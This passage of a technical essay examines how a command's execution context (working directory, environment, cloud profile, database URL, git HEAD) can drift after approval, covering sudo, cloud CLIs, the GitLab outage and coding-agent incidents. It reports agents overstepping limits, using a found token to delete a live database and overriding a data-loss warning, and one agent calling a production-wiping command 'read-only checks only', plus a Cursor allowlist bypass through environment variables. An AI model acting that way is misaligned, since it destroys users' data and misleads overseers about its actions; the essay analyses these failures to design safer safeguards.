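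Even then, the directory can change while the prompt waits. In *Agents randomly switching workspace*, from August, staff acknowledged that Cursor could switch workspaces while a user was typing, and one user's edits went to the wrong project. Folders can also disappear. In *Agent cannot run any CLI commands*, a user of version 2.5.22 had renamed a project folder that the agent was still using. Every command then returned no output and a success status, even `false`, which is designed to always fail. Staff agreed that Cursor should have shown an error.

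Just before execution, the harness can compare the directory the agent requested with the actual one and block the command if they differ. This catches much of what a display misses. Several users asked for such a check, and OpenClaw's later repair also checks the directory at execution. This check would have prevented the misplaced files and the reset without anyone having to read a path. It would not help when the agent requests the wrong folder, or requests none, as in the `rocci` case. In those cases, a person still needs to see the actual directory.

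Users can build part of this check themselves with hooks, scripts that Cursor runs at set points. According to Cursor's *Hooks*, a script that runs before a shell command receives a field for the current working directory, but the documentation does not specify whether Cursor measures that directory. The field was empty in the example Chacon gave when he described the beta version on the blog of GitButler, a version-control tool. The hook that runs after a command receives the command's text, output and duration but no directory, so an audit log built only on that hook cannot show where the command ran.

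One user in the multi-root thread wrote a hook that works around the ignored argument and had not noticed the problem since. The user with the damaged `dev` branch recommended that any destructive command name its folder, check the repository and branch, and stop if either is wrong. Because the check and the change are then in one command, they can't run in different folders.

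## sudo: resetting the environment before an authorised command runs

The Cursor users worked around the missing context by writing it into the command itself. The Unix tool sudo lets a user run authorised commands with another user's rights, usually those of root, the administrator account. It supplies much of the context itself by discarding most of the user's environment variables and starting the command with values the administrator controls.

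The administrator lists what each user may run, normally in `/etc/sudoers`. Each entry is a standing rule that may be years old when somebody uses it. The administrator usually can't see the user's terminal, so the rule has to be safe whatever that terminal's PATH or working directory is.

In the notation used earlier, the command's effect is E(c, r(x)), where r(x) is the context that sudo builds from the user's context x. If the user's context drifts from x₀ to x₁ but r(x₀) = r(x₁), the drift doesn't change the effect. sudo overwrites the environment values and runs the command, whereas binding would compare the two contexts and refuse to run on a mismatch, as OpenClaw came to do with stored environment values.

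How much r removes depends on the settings:

| Part of the context | What sudo does without further settings | How an administrator can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| PATH used to find the program | Searches the user's PATH | `secure_path` |
| Other environment variables | Builds a new, small set | `env_keep` and `env_check` add exceptions |
| Working directory | Keeps the user's current directory | `CWD` or `runcwd` |
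| Files and links on disk | Leaves them as they are | File ownership, mostly |

### Matching a full path

Miller's *sudoers(5)* (2025), the manual for the rule file by sudo's main programmer, gives the form of a rule as "who where = (as_whom) what". For example:

`ana web1 = (root) /usr/local/sbin/rotate-logs`

This lets Ana run `rotate-logs` as root on `web1`. The machine name matters when several machines share one rule file. A rule can also have a start and an end date, which limits how long an approval stays in force.

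The last part of the rule is normally a program's full path. It can also be a pattern, a folder whose programs the user may run, or the word `ALL`. If the rule lists no arguments, the user may run the command with any arguments.

When Ana types `sudo rotate-logs`, sudo finds the file that the name refers to and compares it with the rule. A program with the same name in another folder does not match. Ana's aliases normally don't affect this either, because the shell checks the first word for an alias, which here is `sudo`.

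A rule that matches the program's path with a regular expression is weaker than one that gives the exact path, because sudo has to run the path that the user supplied, and the file there could change between the check and the run. sudo can avoid looking up the path a second time by executing a file it has already opened, which is the same remedy as using file descriptors in Bishop and Dilger. By default it does this only for programs whose rule includes a checksum.

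### One name, two programs

Suppose Ana is writing a new version of `rotate-logs` and keeps the draft in `/home/ana/bin`. Her PATH is:

`/home/ana/bin:/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin`

The installed version is in `/usr/local/sbin`, which her PATH does not include. The administrator can set `secure_path`, a list of folders that sudo uses in place of the user's PATH. A build patch from Gentoo, a Linux distribution, shows sudo's standard value:

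`/usr/local/sbin:/usr/local/bin:/usr/sbin:/usr/bin:/sbin:/bin`

The result depends on both the setting and the rule:

| What Ana types | `secure_path` | File found | If her rule names only the installed version | If her rule is `ALL` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rotate-logs` | Not involved | The draft | The draft runs as Ana | The draft runs as Ana |
| `sudo rotate-logs` | Off | The draft | sudo refuses | The draft runs as root |
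| `sudo rotate-logs` | On | The installed version | It runs as root | It runs as root |

The narrow rule keeps the draft from running as root by matching the full path, and `secure_path` only makes the short name work. The `ALL` rule matches every program, so `secure_path` has to keep the draft from running as root. If it is off, `sudo rotate-logs` could run a different program today than it did last week because Ana added a folder to her PATH in between.

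`secure_path` also affects which programs the authorised program starts. If `rotate-logs` is a script that calls `gzip` without a path, it looks for `gzip` in the PATH it inherited. With an unfiltered PATH, it could find a `gzip` in Ana's home folder and run it as root, even though the rule named the script by its full path.

Ana can run `sudo -l rotate-logs` to see which version of `rotate-logs` sudo will choose. According to Miller's *sudo(8)* (2025), the command's manual, `-l` followed by a permitted command prints that command's full path and arguments. Testing `rotate-logs` in the terminal or running `which rotate-logs` isn't a reliable check, because both use the terminal's PATH and could find a different version.

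Not every machine has `secure_path` on. Miller (2024), in *sudo changeset 15310:564699389bb8*, enabled it in the default rule file but left it off in the program, so a machine with an older or custom rule file may lack it. An administrator can also exempt a group of users from it. Launchpad's *CVE 2010-1646* describes a flaw in the option that caused sudo versions up to 1.7.2p6 to mishandle PATH in some unusual environments.

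### Rebuilding the environment

The `env_reset` option, on by default, gives each command a new environment. The new environment contains `TERM`, `PATH`, `HOME`, `MAIL`, `SHELL`, `LOGNAME`, `USER` and some variables beginning with `SUDO_`, which record who ran sudo. `HOME` normally points to the home directory of the user the command runs as.

sudo then adds variables from the user's environment that match one of two lists:

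- `env_keep` lets a variable through by its name, or by its name and value together.
- `env_check` lets a variable through if its value passes a test. For most variables, the value must not contain `%` or `/`.

The time zone variable `TZ` has its own test under `env_check`, because a legitimate value can contain a slash. Among other things, sudo rejects a full path outside the system's time zone folder.

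Bash can also pass functions to other processes through the environment. Since Bash looks for functions before it searches PATH, an inherited function could run in place of a program that a script calls by name. sudo removes these functions unless a pattern in one of the lists matches both the name and the value.

The reset can itself change what a command does. If Ana runs `git config --global user.name Ana`, git writes to the configuration file in her home folder. If she runs the same command with `sudo`, `HOME` normally points to root's home folder, so git changes root's configuration. But `sudo ls ~` still lists Ana's home folder, because her shell replaces the `~` with its path before sudo starts.

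Users can also request exceptions. The `-E` option asks sudo to preserve the existing environment, and `sudo TZ=UTC date` sets one variable for one command. sudo normally applies the administrator's restrictions to such requests, but if the matching rule is `ALL`, by default the user may override those restrictions.

For users with the `ALL` rule, `env_reset` mostly protects against accidents. It drops variables that a user exported earlier and forgot. A user who needs one of them can set it on the `sudo` command line.

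### Forbidden variables and permitted variables

Before version 1.6.9, sudo passed the user's environment to the command after removing variables known to be dangerous. By default, it now passes only permitted variables from the user's environment, along with the values it sets itself.

Suppose a new version of a program starts to read a variable that sudo's developers don't know about, so it is in neither D nor K. The old method passes the variable on because it removes only those in D, while the new method drops it because it keeps only those in K. A variable missing from D causes no visible trouble until somebody misuses it, but one missing from K may break a tool the first time someone runs it, and that person will probably complain.

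To complete D, sudo's programmers would have to know every variable read by every program an administrator might authorise, and by every program those programs start. *sudoers(5)* states that "it is not possible to block all potentially dangerous environment variables" and therefore recommends keeping `env_reset` on.

Tenable's *CVE-2005-2959* describes how sudo 1.6.8 and earlier used an incomplete list to remove dangerous variables, leaving some that could affect scripts. An Ubuntu changelog records that, after another flaw of this type, Debian's security team reworked an earlier patch for limiting variables so that it made `env_reset` the default instead. To fix these flaws "once and for all", as Ubuntu's own entry puts it, Ubuntu's developers then switched to allowing only known-good variables, but did so only for users with limited sudo rights.

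sudo itself followed in 2007. Miller (2007), in *sudo 1.6.9 rc1 is now available*, called the end of the preserved environment the biggest change to be aware of. Administrators could still turn `env_reset` off, and those who did were exposed to a later flaw. Sudo's *Security policy bypass when env_reset is disabled* covers versions 1.6.9 to 1.8.4p5, in which a user could affect a permitted command through its environment. Systems with the default setting did not have the problem.

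Lists of forbidden commands have a similar weakness. An administrator can write a rule that allows `ALL` except certain programs, but an excluded program can exist under another name. According to *sudoers(5)*, such exclusions are "advisory at best".

A list of permitted variables can still be unsafe if it includes `HOME`. Many programs look for configuration files in the directory that `HOME` names, so preserving the user's value lets files the user controls influence a command running as root. *sudoers(5)* strongly discourages adding `HOME` to `env_keep`, but its sample configuration does so to let graphical programs find a file they need, with a comment that this may let users gain extra rights.

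### Fixing the working directory

sudo resets variables by default but leaves the directory alone. Suppose an administrator wants Ana to be able to clear out old pages on a web server and writes this rule:

`ana web1 = (root) /usr/bin/rm -rf build`

The full path fixes which `rm` runs, but `build` is still relative. Ana can delete any folder called `build` on the machine by changing to the folder that contains it, and she can do so by mistake. Since version 1.9.3, the administrator can add a directory:

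`ana web1 = (root) CWD=/srv/site /usr/bin/rm -rf build`

Now `sudo rm -rf build` deletes `/srv/site/build` no matter which folder Ana runs it from. The rule stores a path, though, so it protects other folders only if Ana can't replace `/srv/site` with a link to one of them. She can't do that if root owns `/srv` and nobody else can write to it.

`runcwd` sets a directory for many commands. With either setting, the value `*` lets users choose the directory with sudo's `-D` option. This is less strict than fixing the directory in the rule, but it includes the directory in the command text.

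The `cd` workaround that Cursor's staff endorsed works poorly with sudo. Running `sudo cd /srv/site` is pointless because the user's own shell stays in its original directory. *sudo(8)* shows how to start a shell through sudo and run `cd` inside it, but the administrator would have to authorise that shell. A person who can run a root shell with any arguments can run almost anything.

A fixed directory is inconvenient for commands that take file names. If every command starts in `/srv/site`, `sudo less notes.txt` no longer opens the `notes.txt` in the user's current directory. This is probably the main reason sudo keeps the current directory unless another is specified.

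### Checks after the command has started

sudo resets the environment once, when it starts the command. An authorised editor or shell can then start other programs with a different environment. sudo's optional intercept mode also checks each of these programs against the rules.

On Linux, this mode can include a revalidation step. After the system loads the new program, but before it runs any of its own code, sudo compares the program's path, arguments and environment with those in the original request. If they differ, sudo kills the process. Version 1.9.12 introduced the step because a process could otherwise change its request after sudo had checked it.

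This comparison guards against changes in a very short interval, but it does not check whether the values were sensible to begin with. It also has practical limits. For example, debuggers don't work under this form of intercept mode, and the comparison fails for programs that change their root directory.

### What the reset breaks

Many programs rely on variables that sudo removes. The usual fix is to add the variable to `env_keep`. The example in Sudo's upgrade notes is `EDITOR`, which holds the user's preferred text editor. According to Sudo's release news, the default rule file now preserves three editor variables for `visudo`, sudo's own program for editing the rules.

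openSUSE's *sudo sudoers.patch* added two folders to `secure_path` that users commonly have in their own PATH, to make sudo behave more consistently with the terminal. In 2011, according to Debian's notes, a Debian machine that lacked a `secure_path` entry after an upgrade could end up with an empty search path. Commands with full paths still worked, so the administrator could repair the sudoers file.

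Ubuntu's early version of sudo avoided some of this trouble by keeping all environment variables for users with unlimited rights, so as not to "drive admins and developers up the wall". That seems reasonable where deliberate misuse is concerned, since these users can already do anything as root. But it also removes protection against variables that users have forgotten they set, which affect trusted administrators as much as anyone.

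Each exception also makes r(x) depend on the user's context again. If an administrator adds `HOME` so that one editor can find its settings, the exception applies to every command unless it is restricted to that editor.

`sudoedit` avoids the trade-off for editing files. It makes a temporary copy of the protected file, runs the editor with the user's own rights and unmodified environment, and copies the result back. The editor keeps all its settings because it never runs as root. By default, `sudoedit` also refuses to edit symbolic links or files in a folder that the user can write to. Its first check for writable folders, in version 1.8.15, had a race condition, and the next version added a check for links along the path.

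### Coding agents usually have no second user

sudo can rely on a boundary between two users. Ana can change her own PATH and her own files, but she can't edit `/etc/sudoers` or replace a program in `/usr/bin`. *sudo(8)* advises administrators never to authorise a program that the user can modify, or one in a folder the user can write to.

A coding agent usually works without that boundary. It has the user's file permissions and credentials, or "runs as you", as the container software company Docker puts it in a blog post. The agent's ordinary work also goes against the advice in *sudo(8)*, because it runs programs from a project's virtual environment, which is in a folder the agent can change. A `secure_path` limited to system folders would exclude those programs, so the tests wouldn't run.

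Harnesses can still copy part of sudo's method, because resetting variables requires control over how a process starts but not a second account. A harness could give each allowlisted command a fresh environment with only the variables the project needs, which would discard variables left over from earlier commands. The agent could still edit a configuration file in the user's home folder, and the harness would have to make exceptions for tools that read cloud credentials from variables.

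A sandbox can restore some of the missing boundary, even though the command still acts for the same person. On Linux, Cursor's sandbox also changes the numeric user ID visible to a command, which can cause problems for scripts that start a container under the user's ID. Cursor supplies the original ID in separate variables that these scripts can use. A command that looks up the user ID can therefore behave differently inside and outside the sandbox.

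### The Cursor allowlist flaw

CVE-2026-22708, a Cursor flaw that the security company Pillar Security disclosed on 14 January 2026, let commands that changed environment variables run without approval, which could change what later trusted commands did. MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) lists versions before 2.3 as affected and version 2.3 as fixed, but does not describe the fix.

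The allowlist entry for a trusted command gave no protection here because it covered the command's text but not its environment. Under sudo's defaults, most environment changes would not have reached the authorised command.

In May 2026, Cursor's documentation described its allowlist as best-effort and "not a security guarantee", and advised users never to choose "Run Everything", the mode without safety checks. In June, Cursor made Auto-review the default run mode, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to the documentation. By September, Cursor described all the run modes, from the simple allowlist to Auto-review, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Terminal commands need approval by default, and the run modes are meant to let trusted calls skip the prompt.

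Auto-review adds a classifier, a model that judges calls that can't run in the sandbox. Cursor warns that the classifier can allow a call the user would have blocked. If a command fails because of a sandbox restriction, Cursor lets the agent run it again outside the sandbox and has the classifier review the second run. The review is needed even if the text is identical, because the change of context lets the command write to places it couldn't the first time.

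## Cloud tools and servers: commands that do not name their target

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code repositories, tried to empty the data folder on a standby database server but emptied the one on the primary server instead. GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours and permanently lost roughly six hours of changes.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives the sequence of events. The site had a primary database server, `db1`, and a standby, `db2`, which copied the primary. All times are UTC.

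1. At about 17:20, an engineer copied the production database to staging, the company's test environment, to prepare a load test.
2. From about 19:00, the database came under heavy load, partly from spam and partly from a job that was deleting an employee's account by mistake.
3. By about 23:00, `db2` had fallen too far behind to catch up. An engineer wiped its data folder and started a fresh copy from `db1`, but the copying program hung without an explanation.
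4. The engineers changed two settings on `db1` and restarted its database, which didn't help.
5. At about 23:30, one of them suspected that the earlier attempts had left files in `db2`'s data folder and deleted the folder again, this time on `db1`.

The engineer soon noticed and stopped the deletion. According to the shorter account that GitLab (2017) published the next day, about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB was left. The engineer had planned to stop work at around 23:00 local time but stayed because of the replication trouble. The second deletion was unnecessary, because the copying program normally waits without printing anything until the primary starts sending data. GitLab's instructions didn't include this.

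GitLab estimated that it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code repositories survived because GitLab stored them separately. GitLab restored the rest of the database from the 17:20 copy because the last automatic snapshot was almost a day old and there were no regular backups. The backup job had also failed because of missing context. It ran on an application server, where GitLab's software couldn't find the database folder it used to choose the version of the backup program. The software defaulted to an older version, which couldn't back up the newer database.

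The engineer ran the deletion in the mistaken belief that the session was on `db2`. It had been on `db1` all along, so the execution context had not changed. The same engineer chose and ran the command, so there was no separate approver. Writing out the folder's full path would not have exposed the mistake, because the path was the same on both servers.

Most of GitLab's fixes concerned recovery, such as hourly snapshots, automated backup tests and a named owner for data durability, but one concerned the shell prompt. GitLab's *Update PS1 across all hosts to more clearly differentiate between hosts* describes the old prompt, which had the form `user@db1:~$` and used the same colours in staging and production. GitLab planned to use bold red for production and yellow for staging, and to show a longer host name such as `db1.cluster` or `db1.staging`.

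This makes it harder to confuse staging with production. It would probably have helped less on the night of the outage, because `db1.cluster` and `db2.cluster` differ by one character and both would have been red. Including the word "primary" in the prompt would have come closer to giving the engineer the information they needed.

### How four cloud tools choose a target

The GitLab engineer was logged in to the server that the command changed. Cloud tools instead run on a person's own computer and send requests elsewhere, so the machine and working directory may not show where a command will take effect. For example, `aws ec2 describe-instances` lists the virtual machines in whichever account the tool is set to use.

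The table covers Amazon's AWS CLI, Google Cloud's gcloud, Microsoft's Azure CLI and kubectl, which controls Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run applications together).

| Tool | Target for one command | Setting for one terminal | Setting that terminals share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CLI | `--profile` | `AWS_PROFILE` | The profile called `default` |
| kubectl | `--context` | `KUBECONFIG`, which chooses the configuration files | `current-context` in the configuration file |
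| gcloud | `--configuration` | `CLOUDSDK_ACTIVE_CONFIG_NAME` | The active configuration |
| Azure CLI | `--subscription` | None in Microsoft's guide | The active subscription |

An AWS profile is a named group of settings, which can include credentials. According to AWS, the CLI uses the profile called `default` unless another is specified. Command-line options override environment variables, which override the configuration files. The region, the group of data centres a command addresses, follows the same order and can come from a different source than the profile. `aws configure list` prints each value and its source.

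A kubectl "context", called a kubectl context here because it is narrower than an execution context, is a saved combination of a cluster, a user and a namespace (a named section of a cluster). Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files* explains that kubectl uses the `--context` flag if there is one and otherwise reads `current-context` from its configuration. That configuration is normally the file `$HOME/.kube/config`, but `KUBECONFIG` can list several other files for kubectl to merge. kubectl takes `current-context` from the first file that sets it, so reordering the list can send the same command to another cluster.

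Google Cloud's *Managing gcloud CLI configurations* describes a configuration as a named set of properties, commonly including the project and the account. Only one configuration is active at a time. Environment variables can also set individual properties, such as `CLOUDSDK_CORE_PROJECT` for the project, so the name of the active configuration isn't enough to determine which project a command will change.

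Microsoft's *How to manage Azure subscriptions with the Azure CLI* explains that most Azure CLI commands act within a subscription, an agreement with Microsoft under which an organisation holds its cloud resources. A command without `--subscription` uses the active subscription, which `az account set` changes. If the new subscription belongs to another tenant, an organisation's separate directory of users, the active tenant changes too.

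### Settings in one terminal and settings in a shared file

`AWS_PROFILE` is an environment variable, so the agent's commands inherit it from the terminal where Ana started the agent, and nothing she does in a second terminal can change it.

The isolation can also mislead Ana. Suppose she started the agent while `AWS_PROFILE` was `production`, then opened a new terminal and set the variable to `staging` there. `aws configure list` in the new terminal correctly shows `staging`, but the agent still uses `production`. Ana has checked the wrong process, and the agent's context has not drifted.

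An agent can make a similar mistake about its own shell. Claude Code drops exported variables between commands, so `export AWS_PROFILE=staging` has no effect on an `aws` command that the agent runs separately afterwards.

kubectl's current context is in a file that every terminal reads unless `KUBECONFIG` or a flag overrides it. Kubernetes' *Configure Access to Multiple Clusters* presents `kubectl config use-context` as a quick way to switch between clusters, and it changes the target for the agent as well as for the person who types it. `gcloud config configurations activate` and `az account set` work in much the same way. Google's Cloud Shell, a terminal in the browser, is an exception, because it keeps gcloud's preferences separate for each tab.

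AWS also has some shared state. `AWS_PROFILE` stores only a profile name, which the CLI looks up in files in the user's home folder. If someone runs `aws configure` in another terminal and replaces the `staging` credentials with those of another account, the agent's commands will use that account even though its `AWS_PROFILE` is still `staging`.

The working directory can also determine the cloud target. Google suggests using direnv or a similar tool to switch configurations automatically when a user changes folders. With this setup, a `cd` can change the cloud project.

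### A deletion approved for staging

Suppose Ana's company has a staging cluster and a production cluster, each with a namespace called `test`. The staging namespace holds leftovers from the agent's experiments, while the production one holds a preview of the site that customers are trying out. The agent proposes two commands together, a long test run followed by `kubectl delete namespace test`, which deletes the namespace and everything in it.

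| Time | Where | Event | Current kubectl context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Ana's terminal | Ana checks the current context | `staging` |
| 14:01 | Agent's prompt | Ana approves both commands, and the tests start | `staging` |
| 14:06 | Ana's terminal | Ana runs `kubectl config use-context production` to read the logs of a live fault | `production` |
| 14:10 | Agent's shell | The tests finish, and the deletion runs | `production` |

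Ana's check at 14:00 and her approval were both correct. What she did at 14:06 was harmless in itself, since she only wanted to read logs. The agent ran exactly the text she had approved, but the command deleted the customers' preview because the shared file had changed in between.

If a standing rule approved the same command text, the gap between approval and deletion could be weeks instead of nine minutes. The command would fail with an error if production had no namespace called `test`. A matching name is more likely because teams often give their clusters the same layout, so that they can use tests on one to predict what will happen on the other.

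### Naming the target in the command

The simplest repair is to add the target to the command:

`kubectl --context=staging delete namespace test`

In the timeline, this command would still have gone to staging at 14:10, because the flag takes precedence over the current context. Ana could also have seen the target in the command. The same approach works with `--profile`, `--configuration` and `--subscription`. For gcloud, a person can also set the project at the start of the line with `CLOUDSDK_CORE_PROJECT=site-staging`.

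Naming the target in the command helps most when the approval is a standing rule. A rule for `kubectl --context=staging delete namespace test` covers one named target, while a rule for the same command without `--context` covers every cluster that Ana might switch to. The harness has to match the whole text, because the longer command gives no extra protection if the harness stores only the program's name or drops the flags.

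The flag can still be wrong. An agent that misunderstood the task could write `--context=production`, and a person reading quickly might approve it. But the approver would have a chance to catch that mistake, which Ana did not have at 14:01.

Ana could instead give the agent its own kubectl configuration file and start the agent with `KUBECONFIG` pointing to it. Switching the context in her own terminal would then change her default file, not the agent's. This also protects scripts that call kubectl without a flag, which editing the command at the prompt would not fix.

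### Checking the account before the command runs

A person or a harness can also look up the target first. `az account show` prints the active subscription, and `gcloud config list` prints the properties of the active configuration. For AWS, `aws sts get-caller-identity` queries the service and returns the account number that the credentials belong to, which is stronger evidence than a setting read from a local file.

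Ana checked the context too early, at 14:00. A check at 14:10, immediately before the deletion, would have shown `production` and could have prevented the deletion. Passing the expected context to the delete command as a flag also closes the small gap between a late check and the deletion, as long as nobody changes what the context name refers to.

Terraform, a tool that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a set of configuration files, can make such a check part of the project. It works with AWS through a plugin called a provider, and the provider accepts a list of account numbers:

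`allowed_account_ids = ["111122223333"]`

If the credentials belong to another account, the provider fails to start, so Terraform can't use it to change anything. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, describes the reverse setting, `forbidden_account_ids`, as a way to prevent the potential destruction of a live environment. `allowed_account_ids` is a form of binding with revalidation because the project stores the expected account and the provider compares it with the real one on every run. This check works equally well for a one-time approval and a standing rule because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

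The protection is optional, and a project can leave it out by accident. In *How can I verify which AWS account CDKTF/Terraform is targeting during plan?*, CodegeassBala described a setup with several groups of resources, each usually configured with its own provider. If someone created a group without specifying a provider, Terraform used whatever account was logged in. A reply recommended `allowed_account_ids` and also showed how to print the account number when Terraform lists its planned changes, which helps only if somebody reads it. The reply also suggested writing a custom check into the configuration. This check can stop the run, but only if every resource depends on its result, so that Terraform performs the check first.

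An account check can't distinguish between two environments that share an account, including when one project manages both. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a developer who worked alone explains that one `terraform destroy` removed both development and production because they were in the same Terraform state, Terraform's record of the resources it manages. The command used the right account, so `allowed_account_ids` would have let it through. AWS still had a backup on its side and restored it, but took 24 hours to make it visible.

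### Why a profile name is weaker than an account number

An AWS profile name is a label that someone chose for their own computer. AWS does not require a profile called `staging` to point to a staging account, and two colleagues can use the same name for different accounts. Setting `AWS_CONFIG_FILE` or `AWS_SHARED_CREDENTIALS_FILE` makes the CLI read profiles from other files, where the same name may point to a different account.

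The profile name can also be correct while the credentials come from elsewhere. Suppose Ana exported production access keys in the morning for an urgent repair. In the afternoon, she runs `export AWS_PROFILE=staging` in the same terminal and starts the agent there. According to AWS, access keys in the environment override the credentials of the profile named in `AWS_PROFILE`. The agent's `aws` commands therefore act on production.

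| Check | Result | Does it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Print `AWS_PROFILE` | `staging` | No |
| Look up `staging` in the profile files | The staging account | No |
| Ask AWS which account the current credentials belong to | The production account number | Yes |

A harness that printed the profile name next to the command would mislead Ana here, much as Cursor's footer was misleading when it printed the requested directory. The flag `--profile staging` would be safer than the variable because AWS command-line options override environment variables.

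The other tools have similar weaknesses. `gcloud config set project` changes the project inside the active configuration, so a configuration called `staging` can point to a different project under the same name. The Azure CLI accepts either a subscription's name or its ID, and the ID is better for a stored rule. Kubernetes has no account numbers. The closest equivalent in a kubectl context is the cluster's server address, which a harness could compare with the address it recorded at approval.

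Checking the account number is not always enough, either. One sample configuration in AWS's documentation has profiles called `dev` and `prod` with the same account number but different roles, which are sets of permissions. A company with this layout would also have to check the role, because the account number would match for both profiles.

Account numbers also have twelve digits, and few people will notice if one digit is wrong. It makes sense for the software to compare the number and show the approver a name looked up from it, so that the name comes from the account the command will actually use.

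### Credentials that reach only one account

The repairs so far are all meant to send a command to the right place. A company can also give the agent credentials that work only there. If the agent's credentials had been valid only for the staging cluster, production would have rejected the deletion at 14:10, and the customers' preview would have survived.

Creating a separate profile does not by itself provide this separation. In AWS's sample, `dev` and `prod` share one sign-in session, and the CLI stores the session's token on disk. A process that runs as Ana and can read that token may be able to request the credentials for either role. Separation requires limiting which credentials the agent can obtain, and an agent that runs with Ana's file permissions can usually obtain whatever she has saved.

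Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, reports a case of this kind from April 2026. According to Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a Cursor agent deleted the company's live database volume and its backups after finding an access token in an unrelated file. The agent could use the token, which had permission to delete production, so the deletion did not depend on a changed or misleading active profile.

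Narrow credentials can limit an agent's usefulness in investigating live faults, which requires some access to production. A role that can read production but not change it covers much of that work. Administrators can also protect the target itself. In Azure, they can lock a subscription to prevent users from deleting it or to make the whole subscription read-only. The lock applies whichever terminal or profile a command comes from, although people with sufficient permissions can remove it.

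### Agents that inherited a production database

Database tools have an equivalent of the active profile. Many projects keep their database's address and password in an environment variable, often called `DATABASE_URL`, and store it in a file named `.env` in the project folder. Tools that run in that folder load the file, so a command can update the database without naming it.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a case where this setting sent an agent's command to production. The agent was asked to change one field in the database's structure. The tool warned that the change would lose data, the agent overrode the warning, and 87 tables disappeared. The `.env` file pointed at production, and the tool did not check for this. Madden was writing for Prisma, a database software company promoting a new version, but the cause seems clear. The agent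 inherited a setting that already pointed to the wrong target when it started.

A command that doesn't name its target can look safer than it is. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, a report on the forum of the hosting company Railway, bushmasterhtps describes a command that took one of its targets from `"$DATABASE_URL"`. The variable held the production address, and the application's tables were gone afterwards. The report doesn't mention an agent, but an approver wouldn't have seen the production address in the command either, because it showed the variable's name and not its value.

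Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an incident at the company, which makes publishing software. A developer had left a `.env` file with full production credentials in a spare git worktree after a debugging session. Claude Code later ran in that worktree and picked up the credentials. It then used Prisma to compare the planned structure of the database with the real one. For this comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow" database that it can wipe and rebuild. The agent supplied the production address for both the database to inspect and the shadow database, so Prisma wiped production.

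Wisp's investigators found the command in Claude Code's session record, timestamped 14:32:39 UTC. The first new user account in the empty database was created 72 seconds later. Just before the command, the agent had described its plan as "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes."

Wisp names the leftover file as the main cause and argues that, without it, the same command would have reached a local database. But the agent seems to have known which database it was inspecting, because in the session record its command took the address from a variable called `PROD`, and it afterwards reported that production was healthy. The leftover file explains why the agent could reach production. The deletion also required the agent to misunderstand what the command does to a shadow database, and a clearer display of the target would not have corrected that.

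In a third incident, listed in the AI Incident Database for July 2026, a coding agent reset a live database with 22 tables. The developer had granted the agent production access, and the agent's command gave the production address as the shadow database. Naming the target explicitly gave no protection, because the danger came from using the production database as a shadow database.

Prisma has since made changes that address both causes. Version 8 doesn't use a shadow database, so nobody can enter a production address in that field. It also stores a marker in each database recording the version of that database's structure. A migration, which is a prepared change to that structure, specifies a starting version and runs only on a database with that version.

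Madden lists a wrong `.env` file among the mistakes that this check stops, but the check stops it only when the two databases are at different versions. If staging and production are both at version 7, a migration from version 7 to version 8 will run on either, and their versions will often match just after a release. The marker confirms that a change fits the database, but telling staging from production still requires a separate check of the database's identity.

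Prisma also plans a service that would run migrations remotely for databases it hosts. The agent would hold a token for requesting a migration but would never have the database's address and password. If the developer had removed the old credentials from the disk, a leftover `.env` file could no longer give the agent direct access.

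## Git: a branch switched by another session in the same checkout

Git stores the current branch in a file called HEAD, so two agent sessions working in the same folder share one current branch. If one session switches branches, the other session's next `git commit` goes to the new branch, even if a person approved that commit while the old branch was checked out.

### How HEAD chooses the branch

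A commit is a saved state of the project's files with a link to the commit before it, called its parent. A branch is a name that refers to one commit, and HEAD normally refers to a branch. Suppose HEAD refers to the branch `footer`, which refers to commit c. According to Git's manual, `git commit` then creates a new commit d with c as its parent and moves `footer` to d. HEAD still refers to `footer`, so it now leads to d.

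HEAD can also refer directly to a commit, a state called "detached HEAD". A commit made in this state belongs to no branch. If HEAD moves elsewhere before anyone creates a branch or tag for that commit, git eventually deletes it.

Several other commands also act on whichever branch HEAD refers to:

| Command | What its text names | What HEAD decides |
|---|---|---|
| `git commit -m "Fix links"` | The message | The branch that gets the new commit |
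| `git commit --amend` | Nothing | The branch whose latest commit git replaces |
| `git merge main` | The branch to take changes from | The branch that receives them |
| `git reset --hard origin/footer` | The commit to move to | The branch that moves there |
| `git push` | Nothing | Usually the branch that git sends |

Running `git reset --hard` on the wrong branch does the most damage, because it discards uncommitted edits as well as moving the branch. The reflog usually keeps the branch's old position for a while, so its commits can be recovered, but edits that were never staged or committed can't be.

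### What a bare `git push` sends

`git push` copies commits to a remote, another copy of the repository that is usually on a server. If the command doesn't name a remote, git uses the one configured for the current branch, or `origin` if there is none. If the command also doesn't say what to send, git uses any push rule configured for that remote, and otherwise the `push.default` setting, according to Git's newer manual.

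| `push.default` | What a bare `git push` sends | Does HEAD decide which branch? |
|---|---|---|
| `nothing` | Nothing, and git reports an error | No |
| `matching` | Every branch whose name exists on both sides | No |
| `current` | The current branch, to a branch of the same name | Yes |
| `upstream` | The current branch, to the branch it normally takes changes from | Yes |
| `simple` | The same as `upstream`, but git stops if the two names differ | Yes |

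The last row describes the usual arrangement, in which people push to the repository they pull from.

Before Git 2.0, `git push` defaulted to `matching`. Someone who had finished one branch could run `git push` and also publish three others that weren't ready. With `--force`, the same command could overwrite all of them on the server. Git's release notes from around version 1.7.10 announced `upstream` as the future default. The developers then added `simple`, which pushes only when `upstream` and `current` would push to the same branch. Git's record of that change calls `matching` "unsafe when used to push to shared repositories". Git's maintainer, Hamano, made `simple` the default for Git 2.0 in *push* (2013).

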